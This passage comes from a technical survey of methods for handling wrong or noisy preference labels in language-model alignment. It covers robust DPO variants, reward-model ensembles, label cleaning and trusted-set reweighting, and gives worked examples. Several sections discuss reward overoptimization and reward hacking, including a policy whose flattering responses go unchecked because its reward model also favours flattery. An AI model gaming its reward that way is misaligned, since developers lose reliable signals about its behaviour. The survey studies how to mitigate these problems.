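With q = 0.74 and ρ = 0.04, the rate falls to 0.65 and the learned margin from 1.05 to 0.63. With q = 0.55, the adversary can push the rate below one half, and the best margin is zero. DPO-PRO thus keeps the model from learning a preference when q is close to one half. But like smoothing, it moves the margin further from 2.20, the value for clean labels.

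DPO-PRO also needs graded preferences, such as the votes of several annotators or the probabilities from an AI judge. If q is 0 or 1, as with a single label, the adversary can't change it and the method becomes plain DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest smoothing such labels first.

### Estimating the reliability of each pair

ROPO, which Liang and colleagues presented in 2025, gives each pair its own weight. As Luo and colleagues describe it, the weights can't be negative and must add up to a fixed total. For a given model, keeping the pairs with the lowest losses minimizes the weighted loss. With 100 pairs and a total of 80, ROPO would therefore drop the 20 pairs whose labels the model contradicts most, but it can't reverse a wrong label.

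Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, allow for three possibilities: the label is correct, flipped or a tie. Each training step works as follows:

1. Subtract the running average of the margins from the pair's margin and divide by their running standard deviation. Call the result z.
2. Compute scores of z/τ for a correct label, −z/τ for a flipped one and −|z|/τ′ for a tie, adding a constant to each to reflect its starting weight.
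3. Convert the scores into weights that add up to 1.
4. Use these weights to mix the DPO loss, the DPO loss with the label reversed, and a tie loss that is lowest at a margin of zero.
5. Blend the result with plain DPO, relying more on the corrected loss when one of the three weights dominates.

Training uses only plain DPO during warm-up. Afterwards, with equal starting weights and both temperatures (τ and τ′) set to 1, a pair at z = −2 gets a weight of 0.96 on the reversed label. At z = 0, all three weights are equal and the method reverts to plain DPO.

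Subtracting the average can put most of the weight on reversing a label that matches the model's own ranking. If margins average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, a pair with a margin of 0.5 has z = −1.5. The same settings put 91% of the weight on reversing its label, although the positive margin means the model ranks the pair as labeled.

Cho and colleagues tested several methods by flipping labels at random and training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table gives percentage win rates against DPO trained on the original labels.

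| Method | 5% flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. DPO | 51.3 | 46.3 | 43.1 | 33.8 |
| ROPO | 55.6 | 55.0 | 65.0 | 56.9 |
| PLC-DPO | 66.9 | 65.6 | 71.3 | 61.9 |

The test used only 80 prompts, so each figure has a margin of error of about 10 points, and the peaks at 20% flips are probably chance. A broader comparison covered 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, with each method scored against DPO on the same data. PLC-DPO averaged 60.5%, while ROPO averaged 46.7% and fell to 12.7% in its worst case, so ROPO's good results in the 80-prompt test don't hold for every dataset.

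### How RW-DPO reverses a label

RW-DPO, the method of Luo and colleagues, estimates a reliability weight w between 0 and 1 for each pair. The weight is the probability that a label reports the true preference and not its opposite. The probability of the recorded label is then

wσ(m) + (1 − w)σ(−m)

At w = 1 this is σ(m), as in DPO. At w = ½ it is one half for any margin, so the pair has no influence on training. At w = 0 it is σ(−m), the probability of the opposite label, so training proceeds as if the chosen and rejected responses were swapped. In most weighting schemes, a weight of zero would remove the pair instead. Setting w to 1 − ε for every pair gives the noise-aware loss.

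If the weights could vary freely, every label that the model contradicted would get a weight of zero, since that makes the recorded label most probable. RW-DPO prevents this with a penalty. Writing u = −log w, the penalty is

λu − u²/(2a) when u ≤ aλ, and aλ²/2 when u > aλ

A fully trusted label incurs no penalty. The first reduction in a label's weight adds the most penalty, and further reductions add less and less until the weight reaches e^(−aλ), the saturation weight. Reductions below that weight add nothing, so the penalty for reversing a label is finite.

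The full procedure is:

1. Train the model with plain DPO and set every weight to 1.
2. Divide each margin by a robust estimate of the margins' standard deviation to get z. The method doesn't subtract the average, so a negative z always means that the model contradicts the label.
3. Calculate the agreement g = 2σ(z) − 1, which runs from −1 to 1.
4. Calculate the current slope of the penalty, v = max(0, λ + (log w)/a).
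5. Set w to 1 if g is zero or positive. If g is negative and v is zero, set w to 0. Otherwise set w to the smaller of 1 and v(1 − g) / (2|g|(1 + v)).
6. Train further with the new weights, then return to step 2.

Developers choose the saturation weight and a cutoff c, with λ = e^c − 1. The first update lowers a weight only if z is below −c. The table tracks a strongly contradicted label, with z fixed at −3 for simplicity.

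| Settings | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 | Pass 5 | Pass 6 | Pass 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut 0.85, saturation weight 0.005 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Cut 1, saturation weight 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0 |

In the second row, the sixth pass takes the weight below 0.3, where the penalty becomes flat, and the next pass reverses the label. In the first row, the penalty stops the weight from falling that far.

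Luo and colleagues used the first row's settings for their language model, where no weight could fall below about 0.54. A weight that low nearly eliminates a pair's influence. At a margin of −2, the label has about 2% of the influence it would have under plain DPO. The language-model experiment therefore tested down-weighting and never reversed a label.

With the second row's settings, RW-DPO did reverse labels in simulations. When only the clearest pairs had flipped labels, it reversed 85% of those labels, and 99% of its reversals were correct. On less clear pairs, it reversed as few as 27% of the flipped labels.

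### Results on a language model

In their October 2026 experiment showing how random flips hurt plain DPO, Luo and colleagues also tested four corrections on the same 20,000 or so comparisons. They used another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, to compare responses to 2,000 prompts with those of a model trained with DPO on clean labels. Each win rate averages three runs.

| Method | No flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
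|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Smoothed loss | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| Debiased loss | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

The smoothed and debiased losses had the advantage of using the true flip rate, yet both fell below parity, while RW-DPO and PLC-DPO stayed above it. RW-DPO's slight rise is within the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 2.9 points at 30% flips.

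It is less clear why these two methods worked. RW-DPO lowered the weights of only 30% to 31% of the flipped labels, along with 11% to 13% of the correct ones. PLC-DPO's corrections targeted flipped labels no better than chance. When 20% of labels were flipped, for instance, 20% of its total correction fell on them. Cho and colleagues had found better targeting in their own test with 20% corruption, where a flipped pair had a higher flip weight than an unflipped one 73% of the time.

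Both methods also beat plain DPO when no label flips were added. Some of this advantage may come from accounting for errors already in the labels, and some from changes to training that have little to do with flips. Both methods slightly reduced the model's accuracy at ranking clean held-out pairs, although its responses won more often.

The choice of judge may matter too. Cho and colleagues used the same Skywork judge in their main tests, then checked some responses from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the 80 Vicuna prompts, PLC-DPO's win rate was 76.9% with Skywork and 61.3% with Claude, so its margin above 50% shrank by more than half. RW-DPO's lead over clean-label DPO is only three to five points, so a check with human judges would be valuable.

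### Weighting individual tokens

A wrong preference label doesn't make every word of the chosen response bad. PORT, the method of Zhu and colleagues, therefore gives each token position its own weight. It ranks the probabilities of all tokens in a training batch and compares the percentile ranks of the chosen and rejected tokens at each position:

weight = γ exp( −ρ(rank of rejected token − rank of chosen token) )

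Here ρ controls how much the weights vary, and γ scales them all. Zhu and colleagues used ρ = 0.3 and γ = 1.5. With these values, the weight is 1.22 if the rejected token is at the 90th percentile and the chosen one is at the 20th, and 1.85 if the ranks are reversed. The weights vary mildly, but γ multiplies every margin in the loss by 1.5, so part of any benefit could come from this overall scaling.

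The ranks are a proxy for a quantity that takes a lot of computation. In theory, the weight should decrease as either the chance of a flip or the size of the token's gradient increases. The rank difference had a correlation of 0.45 with this quantity across 8,752 tokens, so it is only a partial proxy. Comparing tokens by position is also crude, because the tenth word of one response rarely corresponds to the tenth word of another.

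The reported results are nevertheless good. Zhu and colleagues trained models on a public set of safety preferences and measured the share of responses that a separate model rated safe. With 20% of the labels flipped, the share was 56% for PORT and 45% for plain DPO. With 40% flipped, it was 53% for PORT and 38% for DPO. In a test on general instructions with 30% flipped, PORT led on LLaMA2-7B, but on Qwen3-4B its win rate of 53.6% was about the same as the 53.8% of SamS, a filtering method.

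### When the model is wrong and the label is right

Every method that gives a label less weight when the model contradicts it relies on the assumption that such a label is probably wrong. Whether this holds depends on the model's accuracy and on how many labels are flipped. Suppose 20% of labels are flipped at random and the model ranks 70% of pairs correctly. The model will contradict 14% of all labels because they are flipped and 24% because its own ranking is wrong, so only 37% of the contradicted labels are flips. That share rises to 50% if the model ranks 80% of pairs correctly, and to 69% if it ranks 90% correctly.

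When the model contradicts a label, the label is more likely than not to be flipped only if the model is more accurate than the labels. This fits the results for RW-DPO, where between 24% and 50% of the down-weighted labels were flips after two passes through the data. It also explains why a warm-up is needed. Zhu and colleagues show that near the start of training, when margins are close to zero, reducing the weight of randomly flipped pairs removes more correct information than noise.

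Misjudging whether a label is correct does the most harm on hard pairs. For example, a mathematics problem might have a short, correct solution and a longer one that contains a subtle mistake. A careful annotator chooses the short solution, but the model favours the longer one by a margin of 2. Plain DPO gives this label a weight of 0.88, so the model learns a lot from it. With the language-model settings and margins whose standard deviation is 1, RW-DPO keeps only about 8% of that weight. With the settings in the earlier example, PLC-DPO would mostly reverse the label and teach the model to prefer the incorrect solution.

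Biased labels can cause this failure across a whole dataset. In the earlier example of length bias, DPO learned to favour the longer, worse response, so the labels that contradict the model are the correct ones, and a margin-based correction would weaken their influence. Luo and colleagues note that label errors tied to a feature can mislead the initial DPO training even when most labels are correct, and that RW-DPO then stays close to the wrong answer. In their simulations with these label errors, RW-DPO reduced the average error in direction from DPO's 0.424 radians to 0.376 when 20% of labels were flipped. At 40%, the error was 1.02 radians for both methods.

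Minority preferences raise a different problem, because no label needs correcting. Suppose 70% of people prefer a detailed answer and 30% prefer a brief one. The margin matching this split is log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. Once the model has learned that margin, every minority label contradicts its prediction. Halving the weight of those labels makes the majority look like 82% and raises the margin to 1.54, which can make the minority's labels seem even less reliable at the next update.

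PLC-DPO's tie category could protect such pairs, but its weight rises only slightly when annotators disagree, so minority preferences get little protection. On MultiPref, Cho and colleagues found an average tie weight of 0.081 when annotators were unanimous and 0.090 when they disagreed.

### The cost of correcting clean labels

Correcting for wrong labels can also make results worse when few labels are wrong. Kim and colleagues found that plain DPO beat the robust methods, including their own DPO-PRO, when the training preferences had no added noise. In Luo and colleagues' simulations, the size of the harm depended on the method. With no flipped labels, the average relative error was 0.162 for plain DPO, 0.178 for RW-DPO, 0.311 for the noise-aware loss and 0.445 for the debiased loss. RW-DPO did only slightly worse than plain DPO because it kept most labels at full weight.

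These results seem to conflict with the language-model experiment, in which RW-DPO and PLC-DPO beat plain DPO on the original labels. The results may differ because the two studies defined clean labels differently. Kim and colleagues used one reward model to define both the noise-free training preferences and the true preferences, so plain DPO had no errors to learn. Luo and colleagues trained on existing labels and evaluated the results with a separate reward model. Those labels probably contained some mistakes, and the reward model's scores may also have reflected different preferences from the annotators'.

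## Filtering by disagreement among reward models

A margin-based correction checks the labels with the same model that is learning from them. Developers can also check the labels before training starts by scoring each preference pair with several other reward models. Each model's margin for a pair is its score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one, so a negative margin contradicts the label. The mean of the margins measures how strongly the models support the label, and their standard deviation measures how much the models disagree.

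Suppose five reward models score five pairs, with the invented margins below.

| Chosen response / rejected response | Margins | Mean | Spread | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sum / wrong sum | 2.1, 1.8, 2.4, 1.6, 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.28 | Keep |
| Greeting / near-identical greeting | 0.2, −0.1, 0.1, −0.2, 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.15 | Soften or drop |
| Wrong date / right date | −1.9, −2.3, −1.6, −2.1, −2.1 | −2.0 | 0.24 | Drop or flip |
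| Blunt refusal / gentle refusal | 2.6, −1.9, 1.4, −2.2, 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.87 | Drop or ask people |
| Short summary / long summary | 0.8, 0.9, 0.7, 1.1, −4.5 | −0.2 | 2.15 | Keep |

The greetings and the refusals both have a mean near zero. All five reward models rate the two greetings about equally, so it is reasonable to soften the label, which trains the model towards a preference rate near 50%. The reward models have strong but opposite preferences about the refusals, which cancel out in the mean. Softening that label would train the model to be indifferent even though one group of reward models may be right.

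With the summaries, four of the five models support the label, but one extreme margin pulls the mean below zero. A majority vote keeps the pair. Developers who prefer the mean can reduce this problem by first dividing each model's margins by their standard deviation across the dataset, since some reward models use a wider range of scores than others.

### Early evidence for flipping labels

An early large test of this idea came from Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. They worked with HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of about 170,000 comparisons of assistant responses, and with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Their procedure was:

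1. Train ten reward models on the same pairs, presented in different random orders.
2. Calculate the mean and spread of the ten margins for each pair.
3. Sort the pairs by mean margin.
4. Flip or soften the labels of pairs with a low mean.
5. Train a new reward model, requiring a larger score difference on pairs with a higher mean.

The last step subtracts the mean margin from the score difference inside the loss. If a pair has a mean margin of 2 and the new model also scores the responses 2 points apart, the loss is 0.69 instead of the usual 0.13, so training keeps pushing the scores apart.

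About 25% of the pairs had a mean margin below zero, even though the ten models had trained on those labels. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label a separate validation set to check whether a low mean indicated a wrong label. GPT-4's labels matched the original labels on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest means, 54.4% of pairs with means near zero and 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest means.

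The researchers then divided the training data into tenths by mean margin and trained a reward model on each. On the validation set, the models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. After the researchers flipped the labels in the lowest two tenths, the same pairs produced useful models. The highest tenth was not the best training data, because its pairs were so easy that the model could separate them by surface patterns, but softening their labels helped.

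Reward models trained on the corrected data also made reinforcement learning steadier. With GPT-4 as judge, the resulting language models were clearly better than the baseline at handling harmful requests, but their helpfulness improved less.

### Dropping compared with flipping

Later evidence supports dropping doubtful pairs. Yeh and Li built PrefCleanBench, a benchmark that compares 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four public datasets. For each method, they trained Llama3-8B to imitate the chosen responses in the cleaned data and then ran DPO on the pairs. They scored the results with a reward model not used in the cleaning.

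The voting methods used a committee of six public reward models to evaluate each label. The table gives the average reward after some of the treatments.

| Treatment | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Drop pairs if a majority contradicts the label | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Flip labels if a majority contradicts them | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
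| Drop pairs if all six contradict the label | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Drop pairs if GPT-4o contradicts the label | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Keep the 6,000 most complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Dropping pairs by majority vote gave the highest reward on all four datasets. Five of the methods had both a dropping and a flipping version, and dropping gave a higher reward than flipping in 16 of the 20 comparisons across the datasets. Dropping also beat no cleaning in 13 of the 20 cases, while flipping did so in only three.

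Flipping helped Wang and colleagues but not Yeh and Li, partly because many contradicted labels belong to bad pairs, such as those with the poor prompts described earlier or with two harmful responses. Reversing the label leaves the bad pair in the data. Yeh and Li's training procedure probably made this worse, because a flip also changed which response the model learned to imitate. Wang and colleagues mainly measured whether a reward model could rank responses, and a pair of poor responses can still be useful for that.

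A committee may also handle such pairs better than one judge. Yeh and Li read pairs on which GPT-4o and the committee disagreed, and found that the two responses were usually similar in quality. When both were harmful, GPT-4o still had to choose one, so it kept the pair about half the time. The committee's votes tended to split, so it was more likely to drop the pair.

The results with complex prompts suggest that better labels are only part of the benefit, because that method ignores the labels. On Anthropic-HH, it keeps fewer than 4% of the 160,800 training pairs, yet it raised the reward from 6.00 to 6.72. But dropping data can also remove useful examples. When Yeh and Li used the average margin of eight reward models to drop pairs from UltraFeedback, the reward fell from 4.11 with no cleaning to 3.99 with 10% of pairs dropped and 3.73 with 40% dropped.

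On PKU-SafeRLHF, dropping only the pairs that all six models contradict halved the reward, while the majority treatment raised it by a third. This is hard to explain, because the unanimous pairs are a subset of those that a majority contradicts, so dropping only them should be a milder version of the majority treatment. The benchmark's results have no error bars, and some of the differences may come from variation between training runs.

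Yeh and Li also had GPT-4o compare responses to 200 prompts, and models trained on majority-cleaned data won or tied 65% to 77% of the time. Counting ties as successes inflates these figures, since two equally good models that tie on 20% of prompts would each score 60%.

### How far the benefit carries over

Yeh and Li tested dropping by majority vote with DPO and seven alternative algorithms on the four datasets, and it raised the average reward in 30 of 32 cases. In one of the two exceptions, training with CPO on HelpSteer2, the reward fell sharply, from 6.92 to 4.31. Dropping helped on every dataset even with the debiased DPO loss, which already tries to correct for random flips. On Anthropic-HH, for example, it raised the reward with that loss from 4.24 to 5.39.

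The benefit depended more on the data. Yeh and Li repeated the DPO experiment with four other base models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Majority-vote dropping raised the reward for all eight model-dataset pairs on Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, but for only three of the eight on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2.

The results also depended on the evaluator. Two more reward models rated the Llama3-8B results, and majority-vote dropping came first in six of the eight combinations of evaluator and dataset. But one of them, QRM, rated no cleaning method above the original UltraFeedback data. QRM is also a smaller model related to one on the committee, so its scores may favour the committee's choices. Human judgements agreed well with GPT-4o's on 50 examples from Anthropic-HH, but the sample was small and came from the kind of data where cleaning worked best.

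Yeh and Li warn that dropping pairs, like margin-based corrections, can suppress minority preferences. Developers could send a sample of the dropped pairs to human checkers and count how many labels were accurate.

### Scoring responses with several reward models

Reward models can also disagree about responses that a model writes during reinforcement learning. No label exists for these responses, so the developers have to turn the models' scores directly into a reward. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores r₁ to r_k from a group, or ensemble, of k reward models:

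- mean: (r₁ + … + r_k) / k
- minimum: the lowest of the k scores
- variance-penalized: mean − λ × variance

Here λ sets the size of the penalty for disagreement. Suppose λ = 0.5 and five reward models give four responses the invented scores below.

| Response | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance-penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, ordinary answer | 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1, 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
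| Off-topic answer that one model overrates | 0.2, 0.1, 5.2, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.1 | −0.80 |
| Excellent, unusual answer that one model underrates | 1.9, 2.1, 2.0, 0.1, 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 1.32 |
| Padded answer that all five overrate | 1.6, 1.8, 1.5, 1.7, 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.59 |

The mean ranks the off-topic answer above the sound one because of a single bad score. The minimum and the variance penalty both correct this, but the minimum gives the excellent answer the same reward as the off-topic one. The variance penalty is less harsh and still ranks the excellent answer above the ordinary one. None of the three methods catches the padded answer, since the models all score it similarly.

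Taking the minimum score across the ensemble only makes sense if the models' scores are comparable. Bradley–Terry training determines the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, but each model can add any constant to both scores. If one model's constant for a prompt is far below the others', the minimum will always be that model's score and the rest of the ensemble will have no effect. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevented this by adding a small penalty to the reward-model loss that keeps the two scores in each pair centred on zero.

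Coste and colleagues tested their methods in a simulation that used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgement to label pairs of responses. They flipped 25% of the labels at random. They then trained five reward models of 44 million parameters each on these pairs, varying only the random seed, and used the five models to improve a 1.4-billion-parameter language model.

In the first test, the language model wrote up to 12,500 responses to each prompt and returned the one with the highest ensemble score. Compared with a single reward model, the ensembles improved final quality by up to 75% with flipped labels and 30% without them, as measured by the large reward model. With flipped labels, choosing responses by the mean score eventually reduced quality as the number of responses grew, but choosing by the minimum score or with the variance penalty did not.

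The second test used reinforcement learning. The minimum and the variance penalty reduced the decline in quality, but stopped it only when combined with a small penalty (strength 0.01) for drifting from the starting model. With a single reward model, stopping the decline required a drift penalty 20 times as strong, which left the language model noticeably worse. Ensembles therefore let the model improve further before the rewards became misleading.

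Running five reward models takes about five times as much compute as running one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduced this by giving one network three separate output layers, each producing a score. This version also resisted over-optimization better than a single score did. But the three scores come from the same internal representation of the response, so they are likely to share many errors.

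### Errors that every member shares

The simulation by Coste and colleagues was favourable to ensembles in one respect, because it flipped preference labels at random. Unlike length bias in human labels, random flips do not consistently lead reward models to overrate a particular kind of response.

The effect of shared errors has a simple formula. Suppose each reward model's error has standard deviation s, and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. The error in the mean of k models then has variance

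s²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

With five models and unrelated errors, the standard deviation of the mean's error is 0.45s. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, it is 0.82s, and adding more models can't reduce it below 0.77s. The variance penalty doesn't help with the shared part of the error either, because that part creates no disagreement.

Eisenstein and colleagues investigated where the shared part comes from. They pretrained five copies of a language model with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy into five reward models using further seeds. With the resulting 25 reward models for each task and model size, they compared ensembles of models from one pretraining run with ensembles from different runs.

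The 25 models performed almost equally well on held-out data similar to the training data. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, their accuracy on a summarization dataset averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 new responses, they picked different ones more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run gave higher scores to each other's choices, which suggests that they inherited some of the same errors from pretraining.

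Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs were therefore more robust than ensembles whose members shared one, and both were better than single reward models. Even with ensembles, language models trained to write factual summaries made them too short, those trained for summary quality made them too long, and assistants trained for helpfulness overused stock formats. All members of the ensemble rewarded these habits, probably because they had learned to do so from the same preference data.

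Pretraining several models is too expensive for most developers, so much of the later work builds ensembles that need less compute. In *WARM* (2024), Ramé and colleagues averaged the parameters of several reward models into a single model. If two models differ only in their final layer, and that layer is a weighted sum, averaging the weights gives exactly the average of their scores. When earlier layers differ as well, the result only approximates that average. The merged model takes no more compute to run than a single reward model, but it produces only one score, so developers can't calculate the variance needed for a variance penalty. As Eisenstein and colleagues note, *WARM* averages models that share a pretraining run, and such models are the most likely to share errors.

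In a related approach, *UMM-RM* (2025) builds a reward model from several specialized subnetworks, called experts, and merges them because scoring with separate experts takes more compute. *UMM-RM* also cites a comparison in which ensembles of small fine-tuning modules resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of output layers. That fits the findings of Eisenstein and colleagues, because the modules change more of the network, so the ensemble members can differ more.

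### When the policy's responses change

A reward model learns from responses that an early version of the language model wrote. Reinforcement learning then changes how the language model responds. For example, a reward model might learn from pairs of one-paragraph answers and later have to compare two long answers full of headings and lists. Its accuracy on the original pairs is a poor guide to its accuracy on the long answers.

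Eisenstein and colleagues measured the change by having their reward models rank new responses at intervals during training. The rankings agreed less as training went on, particularly when the drift penalty was weak. Developers can take the same measurement during their own training runs. If the rankings agree much less on the latest responses than they did on the early ones, the scores have become less reliable and new human labels are probably worthwhile.

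Dou, Liu and colleagues observed a different symptom in *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*. When they sampled two responses to each of 1,000 prompts during training, the reward model's scores for the two became increasingly similar. They interpret this as the reward model losing its ability to tell responses apart. But reinforcement learning also made the responses themselves more alike, which may explain some of the effect. On a scale where higher numbers mean less variety, responses to harmful prompts rose from 0.07 before reinforcement learning to 0.47 after it.

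Their remedy, MetaRM, retrains the reward model without new preference labels. It measures how well the model separates k new responses to a prompt with

J = (2/k²) × the sum of σ(|r_i − r_j|) over all pairs of responses

For two responses, J is 0.25 if their scores are equal and 0.37 if they differ by 1. Each training step then works as follows:

1. Sample several responses per prompt from the latest language model and calculate J.
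2. Change the reward model's parameters temporarily, in the direction that increases J.
3. Calculate the gradient of the ordinary preference loss on the original pairs, using the temporary parameters.
4. Return to the parameters from before step 2 and apply that gradient to them.

Dou and colleagues argue that this makes the reward model learn more from the original pairs that also help it separate new responses. The argument fails in at least one simple case. Suppose a reward model multiplies a measure of clarity by a single weight, θ = 1, and the two responses in the preference pair differ by 1 in clarity, as do the two new responses. Ordinary training gives the preference pair a gradient weight of σ(−1), or 0.27. If the temporary change raises θ to 1.2, the gradient weight falls to 0.23. The permanent update is therefore smaller, and the model separates the new responses slightly less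 than it would after ordinary training. Large networks may behave differently, and Dou and colleagues found wider score differences after using MetaRM.

J increases whenever two scores move apart, even if the worse response gets the higher score, so wider differences don't guarantee correct rankings. The reward model learns which response is better only from the original preference pairs, which contain no examples of the new kind.

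The reported results are nevertheless positive. Dou and colleagues alternated between retraining the reward model and training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Human evaluators compared the Llama 2 model's responses to 100 prompts before and after reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of wins, with ties counted separately.

| Task | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
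|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 48 | 63 | 72 | 68 | – |
| Helpfulness | 44 | 65 | 69 | 65 | – |
| Summarization | 54 | 57 | 63 | 77 | 69 |

The final decline on each task is within the sampling error for 100 prompts. However, Wang and colleagues reported in an earlier account of the method that the measured reward kept rising in the fourth round of dialogue training while the text temporarily became less fluent. This suggests that the reward was no longer reliable.

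MetaRM's best round won 58% of harmlessness comparisons against a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and lost 18%. For summarization, it won 54% and lost 27%. These results are somewhat too favourable because the best round was chosen after seeing them. The reward model's accuracy on the original validation pairs was about the same with MetaRM's extra step as with ordinary training.

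### Sending conflicts to people

A developer who can afford some new labels has to decide which responses to check. Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, choose them by comparing a single reward model with the language model it will train. A conflict occurs when the reward model gives a high score to a response that the language model was unlikely to write, or a low score to a likely one. For each response, the conflict score is

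| z(reward) − z(log-probability) |

where z is the number of standard deviations above or below the average for that prompt. Suppose four responses have rewards of 4, 3, 1 and 0, and log-probabilities of −60, −55, −45 and −40. The first has a reward 1.26 standard deviations above average and a log-probability 1.26 below, so its conflict score is 2.53. The average over the four responses is 1.90.

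A second measure, Kendall's tau, compares the two rankings as a whole. It is the number of response pairs that both models rank in the same order, minus the number they rank in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Here the models rank all six pairs in opposite orders, so tau is −1. The method selects prompts with a low tau and a high average conflict score, starting with the highest scores if there are too many to label. The new labels then improve the reward model before reinforcement learning begins.

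Longer responses usually have lower log-probabilities because the log-probability is summed over tokens. A reward model that favours long answers will therefore produce many conflicts, so the method might detect length bias. However, the method will also flag good long answers that need no correction.

Liu and colleagues tested the method with a 6.9-billion-parameter language model and a 1-billion-parameter reward model. The two models had learned about mostly different kinds of harm. GPT-4o or a stronger reward model replaced the human labellers. On the safety task, where a lower score means safer responses, ordinary reinforcement learning scored 3.92. With labels from GPT-4o, the score was −1.46 for randomly chosen responses and −3.53 for the same number of high-conflict ones. On helpfulness, where higher is better, the corresponding scores were −2.32 for ordinary reinforcement learning,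 1.06 for random responses and 3.31 for high-conflict ones.

These comparisons support choosing labels by conflict. Liu and colleagues also conclude that extreme conflicts are the most useful, because results were generally best at the highest conflict thresholds, which select fewer responses. This is less convincing, because random selection also improved when they reduced the number of randomly selected responses to match. On the safety task, random selection with GPT-4o labels improved from 2.04 at the lowest threshold to −1.46 at the highest, despite using fewer labels, so something other than the choice of conflicts must explain part of the trend.

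The method also assumes that responses on which the two models agree are fairly safe to leave unchecked. Liu and colleagues justify this by starting with a strong language model. But if that model tends to flatter users and the reward model rewards flattery, the two will agree and no human will check the flattering responses. Developers can guard against this by using part of the labelling budget on randomly chosen responses, including ones that every model scores highly.

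## Learning a weight for each example

Careful labels are expensive, so a project may only be able to afford a few hundred or a few thousand. These have little effect if developers simply mix them in with tens of thousands of unreliable labels. Developers can instead keep them separate as a trusted set and use it to decide how much weight to give every other example. Unlike the fixed corrections to the DPO loss, this approach needs neither a known flip rate nor a model that already ranks most pairs correctly, but it depends entirely on the trusted set.

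### The two-level problem

Let f_i(θ) be the loss on training example i when the model has parameters θ, and let w_i be the weight of that example. The inner level trains the model on the weighted examples:

θ*(w) = the parameters that minimize the sum of w_i f_i(θ)

The outer level chooses the weights:

w* = the weights, none below zero, that minimize the average trusted loss at θ*(w)

A large model soon memorizes a small trusted set, which limits the simpler approach of training on that set alone. In *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018) trained an image classifier on only 1,000 trusted images, and its test accuracy was 47%. When they instead used those images to weight the examples in a much larger set with 40% wrong labels, test accuracy was 87%.

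Finding the best weights exactly would require training a model to completion for every candidate set of weights. Ren and colleagues avoid this by judging the weights after a single training step.

### The one-step rule

The rule uses gradients. The gradient of an example's loss is the direction in which changing the parameters raises that loss fastest, so training moves the other way. For each batch, the method works as follows:

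1. Calculate the gradient g_i of each training example and the average gradient g_v of the trusted examples.
2. Write down a trial step, θ′ = θ − α × (the sum of ε_i g_i), where α is the step size and the provisional weights ε_i all start at zero.
3. Work out how the trusted loss at θ′ changes as each ε_i rises. Raising ε_i by a small amount δ moves the parameters by −αδg_i, which changes the trusted loss by −αδ(g_v · g_i).
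4. Set the weight of example i in proportion to g_v · g_i, replace negative weights with zero, and divide by the total so that the weights add up to 1.
5. Discard the trial step and take a real one with these weights.

The inner product g_v · g_i multiplies matching components and adds the results. It is positive when a step on example i would also reduce the trusted loss.

Suppose a model has two parameters, the trusted gradient is (1, 0.5), and a batch holds three examples.

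| Example gradient | Inner product with (1, 0.5) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |
| (0.5, 1) | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 |
| (−1, −0.2) | −1 − 0.1 = −1.1 | 0 |

The weighted gradient is (0.75, 0.5), and its inner product with the trusted gradient is 1. With equal weights of one third, the inner product would be 0.3, so the trusted loss would fall less than a third as fast.

An example with a correct label can still get a low weight, because the rule measures how much the example helps at the moment. If the model has already learned an example, its gradient is short and its inner product is small. A correct example with gradient (0.1, 0) would get a twentieth of the total weight in this batch.

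Swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a preference pair reverses the direction of the DPO gradient, so the one-step rule gives a positive weight to at most one of the two possible labels. If annotators legitimately disagree about a pair, one side's labels get zero weight at that step. The trusted set has to contain minority preferences at their natural rate, so that its gradient reverses once the model has moved too far towards the majority.

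### How much the trusted set contributes

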